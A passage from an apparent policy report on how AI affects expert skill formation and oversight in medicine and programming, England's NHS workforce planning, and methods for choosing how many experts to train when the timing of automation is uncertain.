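The Norwegian results do not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors did their last examinations about 17 months after their first, and might have improved more without AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. Even so, the results make a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look less likely than the Polish study alone suggested. A loss while AI is in regular use remains plausible, and most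 hospitals will use it regularly.

Patients can benefit from AI even while doctors get worse at overseeing it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI raised detection among both strong and weak doctors in a study of more than 334,000 American colonoscopies. Suppose a group of patients has 100 adenomas, and doctors working alone find 70. The software marks 80, and watchful doctors find ten of the 20 it misses, for a total of 90. If the doctors come to rely on the marks and find only five of those 20, the total is 85. The hospital's detection figures are still much better than before AI, but its doctors catch a quarter of the software's misses instead of half. None of these studies measured the share of misses that doctors catch, though Zhou cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled less far across colonoscopy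 videos when the software was on.

### Do beginners learn less?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The tasks required a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of the programmers had used before. One group had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

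Anthropic, where the researchers worked, says the AI group scored 50% and the other group 67%. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is the skill people most need when they check AI-written code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, though everyone who had it finished, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

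Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant.

| Use of AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
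| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, while the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted to understand the library might have learned more whatever tools they had. The experiment also lasted about an hour, and more than half the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so it is weak evidence of how AI would affect beginners over a decade of training.

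A larger experiment gives better evidence that the design of the AI matters. Bastani and colleagues (2025), as described in Catrinescu's *The Capability Transfer* (2026), randomly gave nearly a thousand high-school students an ordinary chatbot, a restricted one or none. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but those students did 17% worse than students without AI on a later exam taken without AI. The restricted chatbot withheld solutions and prompted students to do their own working. It raised practice scores by 127% but neither raised nor lowered exam scores, so the students needed more than a good tutor to turn their better practice into lasting skill.

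Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost less. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, but they may have been worse at puzzles to begin with.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this was not true among users who had competed in elite contests. Among people who joined in the AI era and reached a leading university contest, those with more signs of AI use did better without AI. According to the paper, this is because contests that ban AI select people who use it to practise more rather than to avoid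 practice.

Long-term evidence is scarce because researchers rarely have both many participants and a good measure of learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that the large datasets on AI use contain millions of observations but do not measure what people learned. Experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

### Do people reject wrong advice?

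Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 Turkish radiology residents on 15 invented breast cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and the researchers had made about half of these estimates wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77% of cases when the estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong. For residents in their last two years, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, the figures were 91% and 89%.

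Wrong estimates lowered the early residents' accuracy most when the case was a cancer. They made the right decision in 12 of 25 cancer cases when the AI was wrong, compared with 23 of 25 when it was right. But no one judged the cases without an AI estimate, so the gap combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. The residents also read written descriptions rather than images, and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, which may have made them easy for the advanced residents to spot.

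The experiment did not compare residents who had trained with AI to residents who had trained without it, so it can't show whether people who use AI from their first day will develop the same resistance to bad advice. Experience may also protect people less when they read real images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that inexperienced readers were the most susceptible to wrong suggestions, but that junior doctors also gain the most from correct alerts. A hospital that keeps AI away from juniors to protect their judgment may therefore withhold it from the doctors who could benefit most.

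Some studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they divide by all diagnoses rather than only those the AI got wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in 32 diagnoses, or 0.6% of those made with AI. Twelve of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. If the AI was wrong in 2% of diagnoses, those 12 would be about one in nine of its errors. Oversight depends on how often people are misled when the AI is wrong, and the rate across all diagnoses can hide this because a very accurate AI makes few errors.

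*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors worse. It did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell.

People who use AI may also stop noticing when they don't know the answer. Catrinescu describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in which 3,132 participants answered questions designed so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, 35% of answers were "I don't know" when people had no AI, but 1% when its advice appeared automatically. Across the experiments that did not pay participants for accuracy, correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Real AI systems are usually right, so people have better reason to trust them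 than these participants did, but also fewer chances to learn when they shouldn't.

### What if AI takes over the practice?

Catrinescu models a firm in which juniors become seniors only by practising, without AI, the tasks that AI cannot yet do well. As AI improves, fewer such tasks remain. The rate at which the firm produces new seniors, compared with the rate before AI, is:

*juniors relative to before × share of their work done unaided × tasks AI can't do relative to before*

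In the main simulation, the firm in 2035 has 96% as many juniors as before. They do 43% of their work unaided. The share of tasks that AI can't do has fallen from 50% to 43%, which is 86% of its earlier level. Together these figures give 0.96 × 0.43 × 0.86 = 0.36, so the firm produces seniors at about a third of the old rate. An average junior would need nine years of unaided practice to become a senior, up from about five in 2022.

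Most of this decline comes from juniors handing work to AI rather than from the shrinking supply of hard tasks. If juniors did all their work unaided, the firm would still produce seniors at 98% of the old rate, partly because it would need more juniors. With more capable AI agents, juniors in the model hand all their work to AI, and the firm produces no seniors.

Catrinescu's remedy is to give juniors a fifth of the tasks that AI can't do and have them work unaided. The firm then produces seniors at 59% of the old rate instead of 36%, which is enough to keep their number within 2% of what it needs until 2050. But juniors do these tasks less well, so the firm loses 4.1% of its output in 2035, compared with 1.5% without the remedy. By 2050 the loss is smaller with the remedy, at 4.7% instead of 9.1%, but a manager whom the firm judges on three years' results has little reason to wait that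 long.

These figures depend on assumed values that nobody has measured, such as how fast AI takes over hard tasks. Hospitals would also need a different version of the remedy, because they can't let unaided trainees' errors harm patients. A senior doctor would have to check each trainee's work before anyone acted on it, so much of the added time would be the senior doctor's.

The model may overstate the loss because it leaves out what juniors learn while using AI. Jeremy McEntire, who corresponded with Catrinescu about the paper, objected that juniors who work with AI and deal with the consequences of its errors may learn where it fails, which an overseer needs to know. Catrinescu leaves the question open, but notes that when a senior signs off the AI's work, the senior takes the blame for a mistake and learns from it. Firms could therefore have juniors investigate the errors in work they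 handled, even if a senior remains responsible.

### Which skills can people do without?

Overseers do not need every skill the job used to require. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a programmer can easily fix wrong syntax with AI or a web search. They tested instead whether people could read code, understand its concepts and find errors. Likewise, mathematicians who check the statement of a computer-verified theorem don't need to work through millions of lines of proof.

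It is hard to know in advance which skills are safe to drop. Programmers may learn to read code by writing it, even if nobody needs them to write it later. A training programme could test whether a skill still matters by giving AI outputs with known errors to reviewers who learned it and reviewers who did not. If both groups catch the same errors, trainees could spend the time on something else.

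AI may also help trainees learn the skills they still need. It could compare the scans a radiology resident has read with those the programme requires, and pick practice cases to fill the gaps. *Reply to Henry and East* cites a 2025 study by Orzeszko and colleagues in which using AI early in colonoscopy training improved trainees' later examinations. The study used existing records, so the trainees who used AI early may have differed from the others in ways besides AI use.

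*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools randomised trials, supports giving beginners AI to benefit their patients. Pedersen and colleagues also want hospitals to give trainees priority for the software, because experienced doctors gained nothing from it in their trial. Catrinescu's model would favour having trainees do at least some of their work without AI. Hospitals could do both by giving trainees AI for most patients and having them examine the others without it while an experienced doctor watches.

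### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Withholding the answer has the best support, because Bastani and colleagues tested it in a randomised experiment. But schoolchildren get clear and immediate feedback on their exercises, while a radiologist may not learn for years that a scan showed an early cancer. According to Catrinescu, no one has tested whether withholding the answer would help people learn that kind of judgment.

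Catrinescu also suggests having trainees attempt a task before they see the AI's answer. A radiology resident would record a reading first, and then the software would show its own. The resident gets unaided practice, the patient still benefits from the AI, and the hospital gets a record of how well each resident reads alone. Catrinescu proposes this as an extension of the model and has not tested it. Residents could also learn to rush the first reading because they know the software's answer is coming.

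Planted errors would give people practice at disagreeing with AI. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used wrong estimates to measure how often residents gave in to them, not to train the residents, so their results don't show whether residents who find planted errors get better at finding real ones. Real errors are also rarer than planted ones and often less obvious.

Aviation is the usual model for periodic unassisted work, where pilots practise flying by hand so they can take over from the autopilot. The colonoscopy studies give conflicting evidence on whether similar practice would be enough for doctors. Doctors in both Poland and Japan kept doing some examinations without AI after it was introduced, but unaided detection fell only in Poland.

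Rules against using AI are also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot, despite explicit warnings. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens.

Supervised tests without AI would show whether trainees had done the practice. The Codeforces findings suggest that such tests can separate people who learned with AI from people who let it do their work. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely, and training bodies could add an unaided test to such courses. They would need to test trainees every year or two, because a trainee who first fails in the tenth year has little time left to learn the missing skills.

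## Are governments planning for fewer professionals because they expect AI?

In medicine, the government largely decides how many trainees there are. In England, ministers expect the NHS to employ fewer people in 2035 than their predecessors planned, partly because they think AI and other technology will save staff time. They have not yet published the workforce plan that should set out the numbers.

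### How the plans changed

The NHS in England published its first long-term workforce plan in 2023, under a Conservative government. The plan would have doubled medical school places to 15,000 a year by 2031/32 and nearly doubled training places for nurses. The planners forecast that the NHS would otherwise be short of 260,000 to 360,000 staff by 2036/37, according to the Health Foundation's *Getting the next workforce plan right* (2026).

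The Labour government elected in 2024 rejected this growth. In its 10 Year Health Plan of July 2025, it promised a new workforce plan with fewer staff by 2035 than the previous plan had projected (Pulse, *Refreshed NHS workforce plan to include ‘fewer staff than projected’*). It also promised 1,000 more specialty training posts over three years. About 20,000 doctors were likely to miss out on a training place in 2025 alone, so the new posts would take at most one in twenty of them.

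Ministers first promised the workforce plan for 2025, then for spring 2026. In May 2026 the health secretary, Wes Streeting, resigned, and the *Financial Times* obtained a draft. Six unions and professional bodies asked the next health secretary, James Murray, to pause the plan. Murray told MPs in July that the work was "largely done", but a change of prime minister delayed the plan again, according to Pulse's *‘Refreshed’ NHS workforce plan delayed again due to ‘potential political change’*. Yvette Cooper took over as health secretary later that month. On 3 December PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026) reported that the plan would be published in the new year.

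### How much of the reduction depends on AI?

The draft would let the number of NHS staff grow by 1.1 to 2% a year, compared with 2.6 to 2.9% in the 2023 plan, according to pharmaphorum's *Doctors dismayed by report of NHS AI proposal*. The NHS employs about 1.5 million people. After ten years, it would employ between 1.94 and 2 million at the 2023 plan's rates and between 1.67 and 1.83 million at the draft's, a difference of 110,000 to 320,000 people.

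The draft justifies the lower growth with plans to treat more patients in local clinics or at home and to use technology better. According to the draft, AI could "completely substitute" for some roles. In others, it could prepare a consultation by picking out the patient's risks and the most important parts of the record. Press reports of the draft do not separate the reduction due to AI from the reduction due to moving care out of hospitals, but they contain some clues.

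The first is that the draft has more general practitioners (GPs), or family doctors, than the 2023 plan. Pulse's *NHS workforce plan must ensure GP numbers rise at faster rate* reports that England might need "up to 49,000 more GPs" by 2035, 23% more than in the old plan and at the expense of hospital staff. The 49,000 is probably the total number of GPs. It implies a figure of about 40,000 in the old plan, which is too large to be an increase because that plan expected the number of fully qualified GPs to rise by only 4%. If AI were the main reason for planning fewer staff, it would be odd to plan for more GPs, who spend much of their time asking questions, reading records and deciding what to do next, which AI can already do well in simulated cases.

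The Royal College of Nursing, a union and professional body, says the draft cuts the planned ten-year increase in nurses from 170,000–190,000 to 50,000. AI may save nurses time on records, but it can't wash a patient or change a dressing, so a cut this large makes more sense if the planners expect hospitals to treat fewer people.

The evidence suggests that the move out of hospitals accounts for much, perhaps most, of the reduction. But this cause overlaps with AI, because hospitals may need AI to monitor patients at home. The supply of people to oversee AI also depends on which doctors the NHS goes without. Specialists such as radiologists mostly work in hospitals, where the draft's savings come from.

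### What productivity growth does the government assume?

The government wants NHS productivity, roughly the amount of care the service provides for the staff and other resources it uses, to rise by 2% a year for three years. The Health Foundation, an independent charity, calls this optimistic. Productivity rose by an average of 0.6% a year between 1996/97 and 2018/19, then fell sharply in the pandemic. In 2025 a group of experts gave central estimates of 0.7% a year for the next five years and 1.0% a year over the decade. Recovery from the pandemic may let the NHS exceed those rates, but only temporarily.

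The 2023 plan already assumed that labour productivity would grow by 1.5 to 2% a year. If the new plan assumes 2%, faster productivity growth explains at most 0.5 points of the 0.6 to 1.8 percentage point reduction in staff growth. The rest would have to come from lower demand for hospital care, savings that the planners count separately, or providing less care than the old plan intended.

Suppose planners expect productivity to grow by 2% a year and their forecast of demand is right. The table shows how many more staff than planned the NHS would need if productivity grew at the experts' rates instead.

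| Years | Productivity grows 1.0% a year | Productivity grows 0.7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 13.7% |

If the government planned for 1.7 million staff in 2035 and productivity grew by 1% a year, the NHS would be about 175,000 people short. The target covers three years, so the last two rows apply only if the plan extends the target. The government's and the experts' figures differ by at least a percentage point a year. That is more than the 0.6-point difference in demand growth that turned a shortage of consultants into a surplus in Srinivasa and colleagues' model.

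New technology does not always save time. A Health Foundation review of the evidence found that barcodes on drugs and equipment were more likely to save staff time than electronic health records or surgical robots. Some systems made existing tasks slower or added new ones. Staff may also use the time they save for something else. When asked what they would do with a spare hour, 27% of clinical staff said they would spend it on patient care and 17% said they would work less overtime. Less overtime might keep some of them in the NHS, but it would not let the NHS employ fewer people.

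Installing AI also takes technical staff, and the NHS is cutting them. The University of York's *NHS digital revolution a motor car without an engine* (2026) reports that regional health boards must reduce their running costs by up to half. Digital staff often count as overheads, so many of the cuts fall on them.

*Budget 2026* (Pye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced a review of NHS productivity and AI. If the workforce plan comes out before the review ends, ministers will be setting staff numbers while still examining one of the main assumptions behind those numbers.

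### The case for planning fewer staff

The government mainly objects that the 2023 plan "did little more than extrapolate from past trends". The plan would have raised the number of NHS staff by 60% by 2037. Ministers cite an estimate by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research group, that every working-age adult would be working in health and social care by 2100. They also object to the mix of staff. In *Government to tackle NHS workforce crisis with refreshed plan*, they point out that the old plan would have increased the number of hospital consultants by 49% and GPs by only 4%, although they want more care outside hospitals.

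The estimate for 2100 shows that the growth has to slow at some point, but not that it has to slow by 2035. The Health Foundation gives a more practical reason to doubt the old plan. By 2031/32, one in six first-year undergraduates in England would have had to choose a clinical course, and universities would have needed enough teachers for them. *Plan B* (Rolewicz, 2025), published by the Nuffield Trust, another health research charity, calls scaling back sensible because some of the old targets were already slipping. It adds that the £2.4 billion the previous government had set aside to expand training did not include the cost of employing the people trained.

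The draft also argues that the NHS has 50% more doctors than a decade ago but patients have no better access or outcomes, and it calls the old recruitment targets "a path to financial ruin". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody knows how much worse access would have become without the extra doctors. The pandemic disrupted care during that decade, and the population is ageing. The Health Foundation expects the number of people with major illnesses to rise from 6.6 million in 2019 to 9.3 million in 2040, even though the government hopes to prevent more illness.

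### The objections

The six organisations warn Murray in RCN's *NHS workforce plan ‘must be paused’* (2026) that the plan risks "overstating near-term productivity gains" from AI. They also doubt that treating people outside hospitals will reduce hospital work as much as the planners expect, since new local services may attract patients who previously went without care. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, also criticised the draft in its *NHS workforce plan appears to be a "massive, dangerous gamble" on AI* (2026).

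These organisations represent people who would benefit from more NHS jobs, but independent researchers share some of their concerns. The King's Fund's *Securing the NHS workforce for the future* accepts that planning for fewer staff is a legitimate political choice. But it argues that the government should justify that choice with cautious, independently checked productivity assumptions, because having too few staff is riskier than having too many. Rolewicz warns that if the NHS trains too few people, it will have to pay more for temporary staff.

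AI probably isn't holding down NHS employment at the moment. The RCN calculates that the number of staff grew by only 1,200 in the year to March 2026, which is less than 0.1% and well below even the lowest growth rate in the draft. The British Medical Association reports that some fully qualified GPs can't find work. In a survey by the medical regulator, 72% of doctors said inadequate staffing made it harder to give good care. England therefore has more doctors of some kinds than it has paid posts for, but fewer than patients need. A government that judged training needs by unfilled posts could conclude that it was training too many doctors even if AI had saved no time.

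### How the Dutch revise their forecasts

The Netherlands has had a permanent planning body for medical training, the Capaciteitsorgaan, since 1999. Organisations of doctors, training institutions and health insurers run it. About every three years, it re-estimates how many people should start training in each specialty, and the government then decides how many places to fund. Its model has separate assumptions for population growth, illness, working hours, technology and the transfer of tasks to other professions. If planners revise their estimate of how much time a technology will save, they can change that assumption alone and recalculate the intake.

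Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden tested the Dutch model in *The accuracy of general practitioner workforce projections* (2013) by applying it to past data and comparing its projections with the actual number of Dutch GPs between 1998 and 2011. The average error ranged from 1.9% to 14.9%, depending on the period and the data used, and most of the projections were too low. Projections over shorter periods were more accurate. So were those based on fewer years of past data, which surprised the researchers.

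The researchers gave the model the actual number of people who had started GP training, so they tested its forecasts of supply, not whether the country trained the right number. As in the United States, demand may be harder to predict. With errors of up to 15%, Dutch planners can't rely on getting the forecast right the first time, but they have the advantage of updating it regularly. Specialist training for a Dutch GP takes three years, so the first doctors affected by one estimate qualify at about the time of the next. Corrections take longer to reach hospital specialties, where training can last up to six years, and longer still if the country needs more medical students.

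No workforce planning body in England has lasted long enough to learn from its errors. The King's Fund counts six major changes to the NHS's planning arrangements in 20 years. The latest change will merge NHS England, which took over workforce planning in 2023, into the health department.

### What makes a plan possible to correct?

Reviewers can correct a plan only if they can tell which of its assumptions failed. If the government published only a total for staff in 2035 and hospitals were short of radiologists by 2029, reviewers couldn't tell whether AI had saved less time than expected, more patients had needed scans, or more radiologists had left. If the plan had stated that AI would cut the time radiologists spend on each scan by 20% by 2029, hospitals could measure whether it had. According to the RCP, the college of hospital physicians, the National Audit Office recommended that planners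 develop their assumptions in open consultation with outside organisations. Consultation would also help reviewers find implausible figures before the government sets staff numbers.

The Health Foundation wants regular reviews at which planners can change training numbers and the mix of staff. It notes that AI will create new jobs overseeing AI systems, which a fixed forecast could easily leave out. The King's Fund wants the government to recalculate staff numbers every two years from observed productivity gains. But in the earlier example, the shortfall after two years is only 2 to 2.6%, which a strike or a bad flu season could hide. Measuring how long particular tasks take would probably reveal a mistake about AI sooner than a national productivity figure would.

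A review is of little use if the government has given up the means to act on it. Ministers want less than 10% of new NHS recruits to come from abroad by 2035, down from about a third. The share of newly registered nurses who trained abroad has not been that low in any year since 1990/91. If ministers succeed, England will have lost much of its ability to recruit quickly while it is relying on AI to save staff time.

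Doctors who can't get specialty training places are another reserve. If AI saves less time than ministers expect, these doctors could start specialist training sooner than new students, who would first need five or six years of medical school. But they may move abroad or leave medicine if they have to wait too long, and hospitals would need enough consultants to teach them.

Medical school places affect staffing well after the period the plan covers. Most students who start in 2026 and go on to become consultant physicians will reach that level in the early 2040s, so cutting their places would do almost nothing to reduce the number of consultants in 2035. Ministers could therefore plan for fewer staff in 2035 and still keep medical school places open, in case AI does less of the work in the 2040s than they now expect.

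## How many experts should be trained when the date of automation is unknown?

Keeping medical school places open insures against a shortage of doctors if AI progresses slowly. If AI progresses quickly instead, the country will have paid to train doctors it doesn't need, and those doctors will have spent ten years or more preparing for jobs that no longer exist. How many places to keep depends on how likely each outcome is and how much harm would come from training too many or too few doctors.

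### What are the forecasts about?

Informed people disagree by decades about when AI will take over expert work, partly because they are forecasting different things. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the median date for full automation at 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). But Erdil sees about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029.

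The journalist Timothy B. Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI is about fifty years away. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), Ajeya Cotra of METR defines this as AI with enough robots, mines and factories to keep growing if every human died, and thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee is mostly doubtful about the robots, and thinks AI could make all of a society's high-level decisions, with people carrying them out, a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. The fifty-year figure is therefore more relevant to surgeons than to radiologists or mathematicians, who do little physical work.

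The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a forecast closer to what training planners need. In April and May 2026, a panel of AI experts forecast when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The experts might give earlier dates now, because they answered before AI's run of mathematical results in the autumn, which helped change Patel's mind.

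Other forecasters expect such AI much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to be superhuman at some kinds of software engineering within a few years, but doesn't expect it to change dramatically in nature. If Lambert is right, some professions will lose their work long before others. *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel, 2026) makes a forecast about particular tasks, which is more useful to a medical school than a single date for the automation of all work.

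AI may also need time to learn a job. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that even a brilliant AI might start like an outstanding new graduate. It could then need from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Ord's median estimate is 2038 for the arrival of AI that could take over the world and has doubled the pace of science.

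A student who starts medical school in 2026 can qualify as a radiologist in about 2036. That is six years after Patel's date, two years before Ord's and 14 years before the expert panel's median.

### Why not plan for the median date?

Suppose a health ministry's median estimate for when AI will take over radiology is 2035. Training a radiologist takes ten years, so a student who starts in 2026 would qualify a year too late, and a ministry that treated 2035 as certain would close its training places. But there is an even chance that AI will take over later, perhaps decades later. In that case the closures would leave hospitals short of radiologists, and it would take ten years to train more.

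Planning for the median level of demand is best only when one expert too few does as much harm as one too many. If a shortage of radiologists would do more harm than a surplus, the ministry should keep training them even when it thinks AI will probably arrive first. Closing the training places could be right if a surplus would do much more harm than a shortage.

Economists use the newsvendor model when the costs of having too much and too little are unequal. It is named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless the next day, and each paper the seller is short is a lost sale. Fry and colleagues (2006) used a similar model to decide how many firefighters to employ, according to *The optimality of an (s, S) hiring policy* (2026).

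Let *Cu* be the cost of having one expert too few and *Co* the cost of having one too many. Training one more expert saves *Cu* if demand turns out to be higher than the number already planned, and wastes *Co* if it doesn't. The extra expert is worth training as long as:

*probability that demand is higher × Cu > probability that demand is no higher × Co*

Planners should therefore keep adding experts until the probability that demand is no higher than the number trained reaches *Cu/(Cu + Co)*.

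### A worked example

Suppose planners are unsure how many experts the profession of 1,000 from the earlier examples will need in 2046. They see a 35% chance that AI will do most of the work and 400 experts will be enough, which is close to the one-in-three chance that the expert panel's figures imply for that year. They see a 35% chance that the profession will still need 1,000 experts, and a 30% chance that it will need 1,300 because there is much more AI output to check.

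There is a 35% chance that demand will be at most 400 experts, a 70% chance that it will be at most 1,000, and a 100% chance that it will be at most 1,300. If one missing expert is as bad as one surplus expert, the planners need at least a 50% chance of having enough, so they should aim for 1,000. If a missing expert is three times as bad, they need a 75% chance and should aim for 1,300. If a missing expert is only half as bad, they need a 33% chance, and 400 is enough. The table shows the average loss under each plan, with one surplus expert counted as 1.

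| Experts planned | Equal costs | Shortage three times as costly | Shortage half as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 480 | 1,440 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 480 | 255 |
| 1,300 | 420 | 420 | 420 |

The best number of experts to train changes from 400 to 1,300 even though the probabilities stay the same. Planners who only forecast the automation date may therefore be neglecting the more important question of how bad each mistake would be.

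The example of radiologists checking AI readings gives a rough estimate of what a shortage and a surplus cost. If the software gets one in 1,000 readings wrong and a radiologist catches half of the errors, checking 15,000 readings a year prevents 7.5 errors. If each error does $100,000 of harm and each check costs $20, the checks prevent $750,000 of harm and cost $300,000, so each missing radiologist costs society a net $450,000 a year. If a surplus radiologist costs $150,000 a year in wasted training and lost earnings from another career, a shortage is three times as costly as a surplus. If each error does only $50,000 of harm, the net loss from a missing radiologist falls to $75,000 a year, half the cost of a surplus one.

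Planners can't reach 400 experts by cutting the intake. In the earlier example, if the profession stops training altogether, it still has 700 experts after twenty years. Keeping the intake at 30 a year leaves it with 1,000, and doubling the intake leaves it with 1,300. If a shortage is half as bad as a surplus, the average loss is 248 with 700 experts and 255 with 1,000. That difference is too small to justify closing every training programme, especially as the calculation leaves out the difficulty of reopening them.

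### What if trainees can change direction?

Businesses often delay a costly investment until they know more. Economists call the ability to decide later a real option. The name comes from financial options, which give their owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. This flexibility is worth more when the future is more uncertain.

*Cross-training with Imperfect training Schemes* (2013) applies this reasoning to employers that can train some staff before they know the demand for their products and more afterwards. Under certain conditions, greater uncertainty about demand leads them to train fewer people in the first round. Training fewer people at first makes sense if the second round is quick. But radiologists take years to train, so a government that waits until 2036 to find out how many it needs can't add more that year. Postponing their training gives up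 the option of having them then.

Governments can reduce the cost of training too many experts by letting trainees switch fields partway through. If future radiologists spend their first five years learning general medicine, those no longer needed in radiology can move to another specialty. Suppose this lowers the cost of a surplus expert from 1 to 0.3. Even if the cost of a missing expert is only 1, the target probability rises to 1/1.3, or 77%, and the best plan rises from 1,000 to 1,300. The average cost falls from 300 to 126. In this example, the larger plan is justified as long as the option to switch brings the cost of a surplus expert below about 0.43.

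Branching helps most if AI takes over one specialty while others are still short of people. If AI automates all white-collar work at once, a surplus radiologist has no other specialty to move to. But the radiologist would also be out of work after choosing law or engineering, so would have lost less by choosing radiology than it seems. The main losses would be the cost of training and whatever the radiologist could have earned before the automation.

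Branching works only if other employers recognise what trainees have already learned. For example, a hospital could give a former radiology resident credit for clinical experience, and a university could let doctoral students in mathematics leave with a qualification in checking AI proofs. Planners could estimate the cost of a surplus expert by following people who leave training early and measuring how much less they earn than others their age.

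### Planning without agreed probabilities

Planners call a situation deeply uncertain when experts can't agree on the probabilities or on how the system works. Planners can then test each plan against several possible futures and choose one that does acceptably in all of them. One method calculates a plan's regret in each future, which is how much more it would cost than the best plan for that future. The planner then chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

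In the example, when costs are equal, planning for 850 experts limits the error to 450 in either direction. The table compares this method with the newsvendor rule.

| Relative costs | Newsvendor rule | Smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | 850 |
| Shortage three times as costly | 1,300 | 1,075 |
| Shortage half as costly | 400 | 700 |
| Surplus costs only 0.3 | 1,300 | 1,092 |

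Minimising the worst regret needs no probabilities and leads to less extreme plans, but the answer depends entirely on the lowest and highest demand the planner considers. Adding a future in which the profession needs 2,000 experts raises the plan for equal costs from 850 to 1,200, however unlikely that future is.

In 2012, English planners tested the number of medical school places against several possible futures, using the computer models described in *Robust workforce planning for the English medical workforce*. *Managing uncertainty in forecasting health workforce demand* applies the same method to Belgian midwives and describes its four steps: planners look for early signs of change, combine them into a set of plausible futures, calculate supply and demand in each, and work out what decisions each would require.

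HENSE's *Review of Medical and Dental School Intakes in England* (2012), which used these results, reports that the reviewers agreed from the start to avoid a "big bang" change. They recommended cutting medical school places by 2% from 2013 and reviewing the number again in 2014 and every three years after that. They also wanted supply to exceed demand slightly, in case of surprises.

The cut came to about 124 of 6,195 places a year. Medical schools had exceeded their target by 182 students in 2011/12, so enforcing the existing limit would have reduced the intake by more than the cut. In hindsight the cut was in the wrong direction, since by 2023 the government wanted to double medical school places. But a loss of 124 places was small enough to reverse, whereas cutting a third of the places would have left each class with about 2,000 fewer students.

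*An integrated primary care workforce planning toolkit at the regional level*, from Toronto, also recommends regular small corrections over drastic reforms for "a future that may never come to pass". But small corrections are too slow if demand changes dramatically. An intake that grows by 2% a year takes 35 years to double.

Gradual change also doesn't suit decisions with large fixed costs. A medical school can admit a few more students fairly cheaply, but a new school can't be opened in small steps. *The optimality of an (s, S) hiring policy* analyses a similar problem for employers that pay a fixed cost each time they recruit. Under an (s, S) policy, they wait until staff numbers fall below a lower limit and then recruit up to a higher one. Governments could likewise open or close a school only when the expected gap is large, while adjusting places at existing schools every year.

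### Which signals should change the intake?

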